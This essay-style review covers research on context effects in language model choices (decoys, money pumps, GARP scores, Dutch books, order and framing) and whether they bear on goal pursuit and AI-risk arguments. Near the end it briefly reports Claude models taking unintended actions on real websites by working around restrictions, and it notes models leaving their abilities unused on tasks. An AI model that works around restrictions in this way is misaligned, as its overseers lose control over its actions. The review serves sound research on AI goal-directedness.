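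A decoy effect can make a money pump possible with only two options worth having. If someone chooses A over B when the decoy D is available, and B over A when it isn't, a trader can offer D, charge for a swap from B to A, then withdraw D and charge for the swap back. The difference between this and a pump based on preference cycles matters for language models because Buchanan and Foster found few cycles but large menu effects.

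Economists have turned the idea into a measure of inconsistency that, unlike the loss bound, does not assume a scale of value. *Does Anxiety Improve Economic Decision-Making?* (2026) explains that describing a violation as a change in preferences requires knowing those preferences, which nobody can observe, whereas a measure based on wasted money requires only knowing what people bought and at what prices.

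For example, on Monday apples cost $2 and loaves of bread $1, and a shopper spends $20 on 8 apples and 4 loaves. On Tuesday the prices are swapped, and the shopper spends $20 on 4 apples and 8 loaves. On each day, the other day's basket would have cost only $16. Monday's choice implies that the shopper prefers Monday's basket, since they turned down Tuesday's even though it was cheaper. Tuesday's choice implies the opposite. A trader who knew this pattern could buy each basket for $16 at the other day's prices and sell it to the shopper for $20, making $8 on $40 of sales.

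The *generalized axiom of revealed preference* (GARP) rules out this pattern, including longer versions that run through a chain of baskets. In 1967 the economist Sydney Afriat proved that a finite set of choices from budgets satisfies GARP exactly when maximizing some continuous, concave utility function that rises with the amount of each good could have produced all of them. *Revealed Rationality* (Andrews 2026) emphasizes that this holds in both directions, so if a system's choices satisfy GARP, no further test of the same data can show that they are inconsistent with maximizing utility.

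*Afriat's efficiency index*, also known as the critical cost efficiency index, measures how far choices fall short of consistency. It counts the chosen basket as preferred to another only if the other would have cost at most a fraction *e* of what the shopper spent. The index is the largest *e* at which the contradictions disappear. The shopper above scores 0.8, because each rejected basket cost 80% of the budget. A score of 1 normally means no violation, and 0.95 means the contradictions disappear if one overlooks waste of up to 5%. Choi and colleagues used this index when they linked consistency to wealth in Dutch households.

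*The Emergence of Economic Rationality of GPT* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2023) applied the index to GPT-3.5. The model divided 100 points between two goods 25 times, at different prices. It repeated this a hundred times for each type of choice, which were risk, delay, sharing money with a stranger, and food. Its average scores were between 0.997 and 0.999, compared with 0.963 to 0.985 for Americans who did the same tasks.

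The scores depended on how the researchers presented the tasks. When they gave prices as the number of points per unit instead of the number of units per point, the average score fell to between 0.698 and 0.901, though the affordable combinations were the same. When they listed eleven combinations to choose from, it fell to between 0.780 and 0.908. People became less consistent too, but Chen and colleagues found larger drops in GPT-3.5. They suggest that when a format was rare in its training data, the model defaulted to common phrases such as "50-50 split" or "all or nothing".

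Later models seem less affected, at least by being given a list. Wang, Yao and colleagues (2025), in *When Experimental Economics Meets Large Language Models*, repeated the tasks about risk and sharing. The table shows the average scores.

| Chooser | Risk | Sharing |
|---|---:|---:|
| GPT-4o | 1.000 | 0.994 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 1.000 | 0.999 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.980 | 0.994 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.953 | 0.968 |
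| People, range of averages in earlier studies | 0.881–0.980 | 0.860–0.967 |

Listing 21 combinations, or asking all 25 questions at once, made only the two small models less consistent. Wang and colleagues did not repeat the rewording of prices that had caused GPT-3.5's lowest score. They found that giving a model a persona made no difference, but Andrews cites a 2025 study in which assigning expert roles substantially reduced compliance with GARP. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) concludes that such results depend on the prompt, the model, its version and the subject of the choices.

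A high score is also weaker evidence of goal pursuit than it may appear. A chooser that always spends half its budget on each good gets a perfect score without planning or considering consequences, because someone maximizing the product of the two quantities would make the same choices. The standard task also keeps one format throughout and includes no decoys, so a model can score 1.000 within each of two formats and still choose differently in one than in the other. Andrews recommends describing the same budgets in several ways and counting any resulting contradictions as violations.

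Andrews also notes that the index can equal 1 despite a violation if a rejected basket cost exactly as much as the chosen one. Indices that measure how much a money pump could extract avoid this problem, but they can jump after a tiny change in the choices.

### How an adversary turns small inconsistencies into large losses

The loss bound also means that a trader can take at most 2δ from each choice. But a trader can take close to that amount every time, even when the system clearly prefers one option.

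Suppose B is worth 50 to the system, A is worth 40, and each dollar is worth 1, with δ = 3 as before. No context can make the system choose A over B without money involved, because the gap is 10 and context can shift it by at most 6. But a trader can offer A plus $4.01 for B in a context that favors A as strongly as possible. The system accepts, since 40 + 4.01 + 3 is more than 50 − 3. The trader then reverses the context and charges $15.99 to swap back. The system accepts again, since 50 − 15.99 + 3 is more than 40 − 3. It now has B again but has lost $11.98, and a hundred rounds would cost it almost $1,200.

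The trader succeeds by using prices to turn a clear preference into a near-tie, so a system can be exploited this way even if it rarely meets near-ties by chance. Tests on randomly chosen menus, including most experiments on models, can therefore greatly underestimate what an adversary could extract.

Inconsistent beliefs can be exploited in a similar way. A *Dutch book* is a set of bets that each look fair to the person accepting them but together guarantee a loss. Andrews and Sarkar (2026), in *Dutch Books for Language Models*, asked 15 models for the probabilities of various stock returns and calculated the largest profit a bettor could guarantee. In one case, a model gave a 40% chance that the next day's return would fall in one range, 38.33% that it would fall in the range next to it, and 81.67% that it would fall in either. The first two probabilities add up to only 78.33%. If each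 bet pays $1, a bettor who buys the bets on the two separate ranges and sells the bet on the combined range at these odds is sure to make 3.34 cents.

Someone betting against the models' forecasts could have guaranteed an average profit of 0.2% of the amount staked with GPT-OSS-120B and 20% with Mistral Small 3.2, and irrelevant details in the prompt could increase this profit tenfold. Nobody traded on these forecasts, so the profits are a measure of inconsistency. They differed between models by a factor of about a hundred, but the average squared error of the forecasts differed by only about a tenth. More consistent models tended to be more accurate, but someone using the forecasts would have noticed far less difference between the models than someone betting against them.

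A bettor can also raise the stakes. *From Prompts to Posteriors* (2026) points out that multiplying every bet by the same number multiplies the guaranteed loss, so a small contradiction can cost any amount if nothing limits the bets. *Measuring Coherence in Predictive Models* (2026) calculates the maximum loss when the system can't lose more than it owns. It considers a system whose current predictions differ from what it expects, on average, to predict after learning more. If *D* is the largest difference between these two sets of probabilities for any event, one series of bets can take at most *D*/(1 + *D*) of the system's wealth. For *D* = 0.01 this is about 1%. If a bettor could repeat the series a hundred times and take the maximum each time, the system would have 37% of its wealth left.

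Inconsistent choices lead to such losses only if the trader knows which way each context pushes the system and the system keeps accepting offers. A person who has just lost money by swapping B for A and back again will probably refuse a third offer. A language model that receives each offer in a new conversation, with no record of earlier ones, lacks this protection unless its developers add a trading limit or a log of past deals.

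## Whether the human comparison holds for language models

People and language models differ in more than their memory of past losses, and such differences matter when applying an argument about people to models. The weak form of the human counterexample, that context effects do not rule out goals, holds despite most of these differences. A skeptic can still reply that people and models are inconsistent for different reasons. Perhaps people have goals and sometimes get distracted from them, whereas a model has no goals and only continues whatever text it receives. This reply is stronger if context effects arise differently in people and models, and weaker if the effects persist as models get better at difficult tasks.

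### A treat or a staple

*Do LLMs Choose Like Humans?*, by Johnathan Sun, Andrei Shleifer and Yonatan Belinkov, tests whether models respond to context for the same reasons as people. It starts from a theory of human choice that Shleifer helped to develop. On this theory, a shopper looking at jam first works out what kind of purchase it is by recalling similar ones. In an organic farm shop, jam resembles past treats, or *hedonic* purchases. In a convenience store, it resembles past staples, or *functional* purchases. The shopper then values each jar at

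*a* × quality − *b* × price,

where the weights *a* and *b* depend on the kind of purchase. Suppose the fancy jar is 30 points better than the plain one and costs $4 more. If a point of quality counts for 1 and a dollar for 10, the advantage of 30 does not make up for the extra cost of 40. If seeing jam as a treat raises the weight on quality to 1.5, the advantage becomes 45 and the shopper buys the fancy jar.

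The theory therefore predicts that hedonic cues will move choices toward the better, more expensive product. It also predicts that they will make the shopper respond less to a rise in that product's price and more to an improvement in its quality. The second prediction tests the mechanism, because a cue could move choices in other ways, such as by adding a fixed bonus to anything that looks premium.

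Sun and colleagues tested both predictions on 12 models with a benchmark of about 140,000 trials. They used 100 products, from chef's knives to electric toothbrushes, each in five versions of rising price and quality. Each model chose between neighboring versions, shown in both orders. Some prompts stated only that the shopper needed the product. Others added a cue from one of five pairs. In one pair, the shopper either had finished a demanding project and felt the purchase was a reasonable treat, or was making an ordinary purchase for no special reason. In another, the shopper paid with either a gift card or money from a checking account. They also raised the premium product's price in steps up to double, and separately varied its quality, to measure sensitivity.

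The first prediction held for every model. On average, models chose the premium product more than twice as often after a hedonic cue as after a functional one. The second prediction mostly failed. It could be tested only on the ten models whose underlying choice scores were available. Testing each model with five pairs of cues gave fifty combinations. In 26% of these, the hedonic cue made the model both less sensitive to price and more sensitive to quality, as predicted. In 12% it had the opposite effect on both, and in 62% only one of the two changed as predicted.

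The 26% is close to chance. If price and quality sensitivity had each moved up or down at random, a quarter of the combinations would have matched the theory on both. Taking each sensitivity separately, 57% of the changes went the predicted way, not much better than the 50% expected by chance. Erratic choices do not explain the failure, because every model preferred lower prices and higher quality under both kinds of cue. Doubling the premium product's relative price cut its share by 15 percentage points on average, and doubling its relative quality raised its share by 44.

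The results gave more support to the part of the theory about recognizing a kind of purchase. Sun and colleagues put eight other shopping questions before a question with no cue. When all eight contained hedonic cues, models chose the premium product 74% of the time, compared with 49% when all eight contained functional ones. Cues also had the most effect on products that could be either a treat or a staple. They had less effect on measuring tape and dish soap, which are plainly functional, and on watercolor paints, which are plainly hedonic.

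Cues also had less effect when the model already had a clear preference without them, whether the effect was measured in log-odds or in probability. A fixed bonus for premium products would shift the log-odds by the same amount in every case, so it can't explain this pattern either. The pattern fits surface violations, as Buchanan and Foster's results on position did.

The comparison with people calls for caution because Sun and colleagues relied on a theory and earlier experiments with similar cues, and did not give people the same questions. If the theory is wrong about people, a model that departs from it might still be choosing as people do.

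The other reason is that many of the cues are relevant to the choice. The prompt ends with the shopper asking which option to choose, and one functional cue mentions wanting a solid replacement "without overpaying". A good adviser would take that into account. The source of payment is weak evidence of what the shopper wants, and it had the smallest effect, with the hedonic version raising the premium share by 36%. Calling the purchase a treat is stronger evidence, and it raised the share by 248%. Some of what the benchmark measures may therefore be attention to the user rather than a context effect in the strict sense. Sun and colleagues raise this possibility and suggest that it could explain why the frontier models were the most sensitive.

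### Copying people

A simpler explanation for human-like effects is that models learned them from human text. In that text, shoppers often settle for the middle option, and reviewers often praise a laptop because it beats a worse one. A model trained to predict such writing could reproduce these choices without using whatever process led people to make them.

Itzhak, Belinkov and Stanovsky (2025), in *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning*, studied the stage of training at which biases arise. A model first learns from a huge body of text (pretraining) and then from a smaller set of example instructions and answers (fine-tuning). They fine-tuned two older open models, OLMo-7B and T5-11B, each on its own instruction data and on the other's, and scored every resulting model on 32 cognitive biases. Models that shared their pretraining had more similar biases than models that shared their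 instruction data. On one measure of how well the models fell into groups, grouping by pretraining scored 0.104, by instruction data 0.028 and at random 0.014. Versions of Llama 2 and Mistral that other developers had fine-tuned showed the same pattern.

This makes pretraining the main source of the differences between these models, but it doesn't show that the models copied human biases. OLMo and T5 differ in both architecture and pretraining text, and swapping instruction data cannot separate the effects of the two. The models' biases also did not always resemble human ones. On one test of belief bias, the tendency to let prior beliefs affect judgments about whether an argument is valid, fine-tuned T5 scored +0.50 and fine-tuned OLMo −0.32, where positive scores match the human pattern. If both models were simply reproducing habits from the human writing they learned from, their scores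 should not differ in this way.

Models can copy choices that appear in a prompt. Yechiam and Tarabeih (2026), in *Mimicry Without Understanding*, invented two currencies, Tenits and Tanas, and told GPT-4o and Qwen 2.5 that they were worth the same but that people preferred, for example, 11 Tenits to 12 Tanas. The models then chose between a lottery that paid either 10 Tenits or 10 Tanas and a certain amount of one currency. When the certain amount was also 10, in 37.5% of runs the models took it if it was in the popular currency but chose the lottery if it was in the other. The same pattern appeared in 17% of runs when the certain amount was only 5, even though taking it meant giving up half the money.

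Yechiam and Tarabeih then reversed the information, telling the models that people preferred 12 Tenits to 11 Tanas. This preference doesn't show which currency people like, because anyone would rather have 12 than 11 units if the two currencies were equal. The models still copied the choice about as strongly as before, and GPT-4o's explanations always described this preference as a sign that people liked Tenits. In another experiment, the models copied the reported attitude to losses equally whether the report covered 43 people or 10,583.

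Describing a human bias to a language model can make the model more biased, even when the text presents the bias as an error. Yechiam and Tarabeih gave GPT-4o the abstract of a paper describing people's bias toward weighing losses almost twice as heavily as gains. GPT-4o then weighed losses 1.79 times as heavily as gains, compared with 1.09 times without the abstract. The prompt told it to answer using only the information provided, so that instruction may explain part of the change. But Bini, Cong and colleagues (2026), in *Behavioral Economics of AI*, found a similar effect without that instruction. When they gave models a summary of the classic findings on human errors in choices about risk and told them to avoid those errors, rational answers fell by about 29%.

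These experiments show that models copy from the prompt, which makes it more plausible, but does not establish, that they also copy from the training data. Imitation cannot be the only cause of bias, however. *Large Language Model Reasoning Failures* (2026), a survey, lists three sources: human text, training on the judgments of human raters, who have biases of their own, and the model's architecture. In most language models, each token can draw only on the tokens before it, which can produce order effects whatever the training data contain.

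Buchanan and Foster suspect that sensitivity to position also makes models vulnerable to added options, which would give menu effects in models a cause that people lack. They report that models with a strong position bias between identical portfolios tend to violate IIA most, but their scores support this only weakly, with a correlation of about 0.24 across the twelve models. Gemma 2 9B, for instance, treated identical portfolios almost equally but had one of the worst IIA scores.

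Some effects run the opposite way from the human ones. *The Long Road to the Same Answer* (Kraishan, 2026) tested seven models on 30 short management scenarios covering six biases. Each scenario had a neutral version and one designed to trigger the bias, and the score ran from −1 to 1, with positive values for shifts in the human direction. Only anchoring, in which an arbitrary number pulls an estimate toward itself, was human-like, at +0.16. Framing scored −0.34, meaning that describing outcomes as gains or losses shifted the models in the opposite direction from people. With five scenarios per bias, the reversal was statistically significant for framing but not for three other biases that leaned the same way.

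To the extent that models copy human inconsistency, that inconsistency is weaker evidence against their having stable goals. Suppose that learning from human text would produce decoy effects in 80% of models with stable goals and in 80% of models without them. Finding a decoy effect in a model would then not change the odds that it has stable goals, so it would neither support the skeptic's case nor give anyone reason to feel safer. The same text also describes people making plans and overcoming obstacles, so a model that learned decoy effects from it could have learned those habits too.

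The best reason for applying the strong form of the human counterexample to models fails, because a model could copy people's inconsistent choices without the safeguards that limit the harm, such as reconsidering, remembering past losses and ignoring decoys when one option is clearly better. Yechiam and Tarabeih found a weak form of one safeguard, in that copying became less common as it became more expensive. But few people would give up half their money to be paid in a more popular currency of equal value.

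### Order and framing in models that reason

Unlike the people in the decoy experiments, language models can become more intelligent from one year to the next. Many now work through a problem at length before answering. If context effects come from hasty judgment, these *reasoning models* should show them less.

Ge, Zhang and Vorobeychik (2026) found this in *Mind the (DH) Gap!*. They gave 20 models and 360 people three pairs of gambles, described as either chances to win or chances to lose and presented in both orders. The table shows the versions with winnings.

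| Option A | Average payoff | Option B | Average payoff |
|---|---:|---|---:|
| 33% chance of $100 | $33.00 | 34% chance of $96 | $32.64 |
| 80% chance of $5,000 | $4,000 | $3,500 for certain | $3,500 |
| 10% chance of $7 | $0.70 | 20% chance of $4 | $0.80 |

Reasoning models such as GPT-5.1, DeepSeek-R1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro made almost the same choices whichever option came first, and changing gains to losses hardly affected their choices. Those choices had a correlation of 0.86 to 1 with those of a hypothetical chooser who always takes the option with the better average payoff. For conversational models, including GPT-4.1 and Claude Haiku 4.5, the correlation was below 0.5, and both the order of the options and their framing as gains or losses had large effects.

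Ge and colleagues looked for the cause by comparing pairs of open models that differ mainly in their later training. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct behaved like the conversational models, while the version trained for mathematics behaved like the reasoning models. The researchers found the same pattern in other pairs and concluded that training for mathematical reasoning was the key difference.

The results do not support the idea, suggested by the human counterexample, that these models are inconsistent in the same way as people and to the same degree. No leading model's choices had a correlation above 0.42 with people's. On these gambles, order and framing affected the conversational models much more than they affected people, and the reasoning models followed average payoffs far more closely than people did. Part of the difference in consistency between people and the conversational models may be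 an artifact, since Ge and colleagues treated the 360 people as a single chooser. If about half of a crowd picks each gamble under every description, the crowd looks consistent even when many of its members have switched.

Other studies found no such benefit from reasoning. When Sun and colleagues turned on the thinking mode of four Qwen 3 models, the effect of shopping cues grew in two and did not shrink in any. Larger models were not reliably less sensitive to the cues either. The two largest Qwen 3 models were less sensitive than the two smallest, but Gemma 3 27B was about three times as sensitive as Gemma 3 4B. GPT 5.4 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, which both reasoned before answering, were on average more sensitive than Qwen 3 32B.

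Kraishan compared reasoning models with similar models that answer at once and found that the reasoning models were no less biased. The average shift between the two versions of a scenario was 0.03 larger for the reasoning models, a difference that could easily be chance. Allowing more thinking did not reliably reduce bias either, but this result covers a narrower range of thinking lengths than the requested limits, which went up to 8,192 tokens. GPT-5.1 used about 117 tokens at each of the higher limits, and Claude Haiku 4.5 averaged at most 620. DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3 thought for longer but largely did not follow the limits.

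*LLMs Contain Multitudes* (2026) tested how a description of the setting changes a model's choices between countries. Llama-3.3-70B showed the context effects even when it had to answer without reasoning, so reasoning had not created them. The effects were smaller without reasoning but easier to detect, because the answers were less noisy. When the order of the two countries changed, the model was also more consistent without reasoning (87.7%) than with it (81.6%).

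### Choices with a right answer

Arithmetic can settle a choice between gambles, unlike a choice between jams. A model that multiplies 0.33 by 100 and 0.34 by 96 gets 33 and 32.64, whichever gamble comes first. No similar calculation shows whether a better knife is worth another $20 to a stranger. Reasoning might therefore remove context effects when a rule determines the answer, but not when the model has to weigh one good against another.

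The first pair of gambles supports this explanation. Their average payoffs differ by only about 1%, so context effects should persist here if they depend only on how close the options are. Yet order and framing had almost no effect on reasoning models. A definite method of comparison probably protected them, since the gap in value was too small to do so.

Making the calculation harder also weakened the benefit. In another version of the task, Ge and colleagues replaced the stated odds with a list of 20 or 100 past payoffs, so the model had to estimate the averages. The leading reasoning models moved modestly away from the best average payoff, while most of the open reasoning models moved much further from it.

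Both studies tested Qwen 3 models, so differences between model families are unlikely to explain the conflict with the shopping results. After training to reason, Qwen3-30B behaved like a payoff maximizer on gambles with stated odds, but thinking did not make other Qwen 3 models less susceptible to shopping cues. The portfolio results fit this pattern too. Choosing a portfolio means trading return against risk, which no formula can settle without a stated attitude to risk, and reasoning increased the position effect in all four models that Buchanan and Foster tested.

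An earlier study by Bini and colleagues shows a similar contrast. They asked 12 models from four companies 16 classic psychology questions, 100 times each. Ten concerned beliefs, such as how to update a probability, and had correct answers. The other six concerned preferences. In one, people who have been given $1,000 usually prefer a sure extra $500 to an even chance of another $1,000. But when they are given $2,000 and the same final outcomes are described as losses, most prefer to gamble.

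Newer and larger models were more rational on questions about beliefs but more human-like on questions about preferences. Gemini 1.0 Pro gave the correct answer most of the time on two of the ten belief questions, the small Gemini 1.5 Flash on five, and Gemini 1.5 Pro on all ten. Claude 2 gave the human-like answer most of the time on one of the six preference questions, the small Claude 3 Haiku on three, and Claude 3 Opus on four. The improvement on beliefs had limits. In a forecasting task, the large models predicted the next value in a series well, but they made the same kind of error as people when predicting five steps ahead.

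These models date from 2023 and 2024, before the reasoning models that Ge and colleagues tested, and are now several generations old. The trend toward human-like preferences has not continued everywhere, since GPT-5.1 and DeepSeek-R1 hardly showed the inconsistency of switching between gains and losses. Bini and colleagues guess that training on human ratings had made models' preferences more human. Ge and colleagues examined successive training stages of the open Olmo 3 models and saw no systematic effect from the stage that uses preference data, which counts slightly against that guess.

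A calculable answer helps only if the model does the calculation, which training in mathematics presumably encourages. In the mock shop, GPT-4.1 sometimes missed the cheaper of otherwise identical products, although finding it required only comparing prices.

A rival explanation for the difference between gambles and shopping is that reasoning could help a model discard details it recognizes as irrelevant and act on those that seem to matter. The order of two gambles carries no information, but a shopper's mention of a treat may. Tak, Banayeeanzade and colleagues (2026), in *Sparks of Rationality*, found both behaviors. Models that reasoned complied better with four axioms of expected utility theory, including transitivity and the independence axiom for gambles. A small Qwen3 model that reasoned also followed average payoffs closely when choosing between a gamble and a certain sum. But a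 prompt that told it to feel fear made it refuse almost every gamble, however favorable, and one that induced anger made it accept bad ones.

On many tasks, such emotional prompts had little effect on decisions unless the model reasoned first. In an example of this reasoning from Tak and colleagues, the model works out that the gamble is worth more, then avoids it because the user wants it to show fear. The model's choice depends on context here because it is following the prompt rather than being confused by it.

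The rival explanation doesn't explain order effects well. Position carried no more information in the portfolios or the choices between countries than it did in the gambles, yet reasoning made order effects worse in those two tasks. The lack of a definite answer explains that better. Both explanations may be partly right. In a simple, direct test, which none of these studies ran, an experimenter would keep the products and cues the same but tell the model in half of the trials to buy whatever offers the most quality points per dollar. If the cues lost their effect only in those trials, the lack of a rule for choosing would be the cause.

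### If the effects fade and if they persist

Effects that fade when a model reasons look like correctable errors. A skeptic who relies on them is counting on errors that developers have every reason to fix, because customers do not want an agent whose decisions depend on which option comes first. Each fix would also make the model more like the maximizer in the classic argument for catastrophe, as has largely happened already on simple gambles with stated odds. Menu effects may be different. None of these studies of reasoning added an option to a menu, so they don't show whether reasoning removes violations of IIA and regularity as it removes order effects in gambles.

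Context effects that persist in capable models would also weaken the skeptic's argument by showing that language models themselves can be both inconsistent and competent, without relying on evidence from people. GPT 5.4 and Gemini 3.5 Flash were among the most capable models in the shopping study and were also very sensitive to cues. Their sensitivity seems to work differently from people's, but the skeptic would still need to show that this particular mechanism prevents goal pursuit. The models' failure to reweight price and quality as people do is not evidence of that.

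If the context effects persist, they would still give skeptics some support. Some versions of the classic argument assume that training a system to be more capable also makes its preferences more coherent. The shopping results are evidence against that assumption, as Sohl-Dickstein's "hot mess" view would predict, but only for choices in which nobody has specified how to trade one good against another.

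Reasoning models chose consistently when they could calculate the answer. They maximized average payoffs without being told to, although a cautious person could sensibly prefer $3,500 for certain to an 80% chance of $5,000. A model may therefore have no stable view on how much a better jar of jam is worth and still be very consistent in pursuing an objective it can calculate. Experiments with products like jam and knives can easily miss that consistency, and only longer tasks can show whether a model keeps to such an objective over many steps.

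## Goal pursuit in models whose choices depend on context

According to the strong form of the human counterexample, a system pursues its goals about as well with context effects as without them. To test this directly, an experimenter would measure how far decoys, order and framing move a model's choices, and how often the same model reaches the goal in a task of many steps. The experimenter would also need to weaken the context effects, for example by further training, and see whether the model then succeeds more often. Comparing different models would not be enough, because a more capable model might be both less affected by context and more successful without one causing the other.

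The experiments on menu effects by Valkanova and Yordanov, Buchanan and Foster, and Rajput and colleagues covered only single choices. Buchanan and Foster weakened the effects in one model by training it, but did not then give it a long task. The studies of goal pursuit below did not add decoys. Experiments on shopping agents come close to testing both, since sales techniques made the agents fail at their task, but buying one product is a short task. The evidence on the strong form therefore has to come from separate experiments, a few of which cover the same model.

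### A score for goal-directedness

Measuring goal pursuit requires a definition that does not count every behavior as pursuing a goal. MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, start from the philosopher Daniel Dennett's view that we may attribute a goal to a system when doing so helps us predict what it will do. Their score measures how much assuming the goal improves those predictions.

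Their example is a mouse in the middle of a corridor, with cheese equally likely to be at either end. The mouse moves toward the cheese 80% of the time. The proposed goal assigns a value of 1 to getting the cheese and −1 to missing it. The next step is to work out how a mouse with this goal would behave. Since real mice make mistakes, MacDermott and colleagues consider a whole range of imaginary mice, from hopeless to perfect, each of which is as random as its success rate allows. Such a mouse moves toward the cheese with probability

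P(toward) = e^β / (e^β + e^−β),

where β sets how strongly the cheese affects its choice. At β = 0 the mouse tosses a coin, and as β grows it almost always goes the right way. The imaginary mouse that best predicts the real one has β = ln 2, which gives a probability of 80%.

The last step compares this prediction with a coin toss by averaging the logarithm of the probability that each assigned to what the imaginary mouse did. The average is 0.8 ln 0.8 + 0.2 ln 0.2, or −0.50, for the prediction and ln 0.5, or −0.69, for the coin toss. The score is the difference, 0.19 nats. A mouse that moves at random scores 0, and one that always finds the cheese scores 0.69, the maximum for a choice between two directions. A mouse that reliably avoids the cheese also scores 0.69, because the measure detects a strong relationship to the outcome in either direction.

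On this measure, a context effect reduces goal-directedness only if it lowers the overall success rate. Suppose a lamp is on half the time, and the mouse goes to the cheese 95% of the time when it is on and 65% when it is off. The lamp does not affect the value of the cheese, so the imaginary mice ignore it, and the best of them still predicts a success rate of 80%. The score is again 0.19, the same as for a mouse that the lamp does not affect. But scoring the two conditions separately gives 0.49 with the lamp on and 0.05 with it off, so the overall score can hide a condition in which the mouse hardly pursues the cheese.

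The result depends heavily on which outcomes the experimenter considers. If goals may refer to the system's own actions, any system that always acts the same way in the same situation gets the maximum score, the same problem the twitching creature raised. MacDermott and colleagues avoid this by defining goals over outcomes such as getting the cheese, and they warn that scoring a language model on the text it produces would not be very informative. A low score may only mean that the experimenter looked at the wrong outcome. Easy goals also produce low scores. In a small grid with a cliff along one side, a perfect player's score fell as the target area grew, because reaching a large target is weaker evidence of trying to reach it.

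*Towards Measuring Goal-Directedness in AI Systems* (Xu and Rivera, 2024) instead proposes measuring how much more likely a pattern of behavior would be if it came from pursuing a randomly chosen reward than if the behavior itself were chosen at random. Researchers have so far tested both measures mainly in toy environments, and neither has a standard version for language models that carry out tasks.

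### Ability left unused

A model can fail at a task because it lacks the ability or because it does not use the ability it has. Only the second kind of failure suggests weak goal pursuit. Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, separate the two with the ratio

(actual performance − random performance) / (performance with full use of ability − random performance).

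A score of 1 means the model did as well as its abilities allow, even if it did badly. In one task the model had to build the tallest tower it could from two blocks. The blocks were between 5 and 10 cm tall, and the model could measure each as often as it liked, but every measurement contained a random error of about 10%. Two blocks picked at random make a tower of 15 cm on average. To use invented figures, if a model's measuring ability would allow an average of 17.5 cm and its towers actually averaged 17 cm, it would score (17 − 15)/(17.5 − 15), or 0.8.

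Everitt and colleagues estimated how well each model would do if it fully used its ability. They gave it the measuring task on its own, recorded its errors, and simulated a builder that made the same errors and always chose the two blocks that seemed tallest. In other tasks, the models had to divide blocks into two towers of nearly equal height, and to build the towers while some actions went wrong and unrelated Wikipedia passages appeared among the status updates.

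In tests of eight models from Google, OpenAI and Anthropic in spring 2025, most fell short of 1, especially when they had to gather information. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash came closest. Every model took fewer measurements when measuring was the first stage of a larger task than when it was the whole task. Gemini 1.5 Pro measured each block once, wrote that it should probably measure again, then built a poor tower without doing so. The longer conversation did not explain the decline.

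Gemini 2.0 Flash also built better towers when prompted to "really go for it" and worse ones when told that its answer didn't matter. Encouragement did not close the gap. The models ranked in roughly the same order on all four main tasks, and all but the Gemini models kept a similar order when Everitt and colleagues tested how readily each one rebuilt a tower that kept falling down. If these rankings reflect a stable trait, researchers could measure decoy effects in the same models to see whether the most susceptible are also the least persistent.

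GPT-4o's results allow a rough comparison. Its consistency scores were almost perfect when Wang and colleagues asked it to divide money between goods at different prices. In the block tasks, it was nearly flawless at building a specified arrangement but did no better than other models when it had to choose the arrangement first, which gave it a low goal-directedness score. The two studies may have used different versions of GPT-4o, and their tasks have little in common. Still, the comparison suggests that consistent choices and sustained effort don't always occur together, so a skeptic cannot simply infer a model's effort from the consistency of its choices.

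A model can also score low because it is pursuing other goals. Developers often train models to keep answers short and finish promptly, so a model that stops measuring early may be putting those aims ahead of the tower. Everitt and colleagues measured only pursuit of the goal in the prompt. Their results are also more than a year and a half old, and they excluded the reasoning models they tried because these kept making up the environment's replies.

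### A key that opens nothing

Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) come closest to a direct test in *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*. They gave GPT-OSS-20B, an open model from OpenAI, a map of a grid with walls and asked it to reach a goal square one move at a time. They then changed irrelevant features of the grid and checked whether the model still reached the goal.

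Rotating or reflecting the map, or swapping the start and the goal, changes the presentation but not the length of the best route. None of these changes made a statistically significant difference to the model's performance. The model did significantly worse on harder grids. The share of moves that lay on a best route fell from 97.3% on the smallest grids to 78.7% on the largest, and from 100% with no walls to 66.6% in full mazes.

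Other changes added an object that looked worth having. When a locked door blocked the way, the model fetched the key and reached the goal in every run. With the door removed, the key was useless, but the model still picked it up in 17% of runs, and three quarters of its wasted moves were toward the key. It nevertheless reached the goal in 98.9% of runs.

Another grid had two equally short routes, one of which passed over a useless key. The model took the route with the key in 67.3% of runs, whereas an agent indifferent between the routes would take it about half the time. The model reached the goal in 71.4% of runs on the grid with the key and 75.5% on the same grid without it. With about a hundred runs of each kind, this four-point gap could easily be due to chance.

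This is the pattern one would expect from surface violations. An irrelevant object, a key, determined which of two equally good routes the model took and sometimes caused a detour, but it seldom stopped the model from reaching its goal. The key is not a decoy in the technical sense, since it is not an inferior version of another option, and the experiment does not test IIA or regularity. Arghal and colleagues suspect that the model had learned to associate keys with progress in games.

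To find the source of the model's mistakes, they also trained a small classifier to reconstruct the map from the model's internal activity. On average, 57.9% of the moves that were wrong on the real grid were right on the reconstructed one, so many mistakes may have come from an imprecise internal representation of the grid rather than weak pursuit of the goal. But the reconstruction is only approximate, and attempts to change the model's moves by editing its internal activity mostly failed, so this result does not establish that the reconstructed map guided the moves.

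GPT-OSS-20B also made circular choices about whom a runaway car should hit in the experiment by Chawla and colleagues. The same model can thus lack a single ranking of people to protect and still reach a square on a grid almost every time. This supports the weak form of the counterexample without relying on evidence from humans. It supports the strong form less, because the navigation task did not involve the moral dilemmas.

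Real work takes much longer than crossing a grid. The research organization METR measures an agent's *time horizon*, which is how long a skilled person takes to do tasks that the agent completes half the time. In early 2025 METR estimated Claude 3.7 Sonnet's time horizon at around 50 minutes. As of late 2026, the strongest agents often finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more.

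An agent that often makes serious errors will rarely finish such tasks. If a task has 100 steps and any mistake ruins it, an agent that finishes half the time must get each step right about 99.3% of the time. Agents that notice and repair mistakes can make more of them and still finish. Either way, context effects cannot be causing many mistakes that these agents fail to repair. This is good evidence that models can pursue assigned goals over long periods despite context effects, but it does not show how much better they would do without them.

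Agents can also persist in ways nobody wanted. Anthropic reported in *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (October 2026) that Claude models had taken unintended actions on real websites, in most cases by working around a restriction instead of stopping. Because these were incidents rather than controlled tests, we can't tell from them whether a decoy option would have changed the same models' choices.

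### Steadier rankings in larger models

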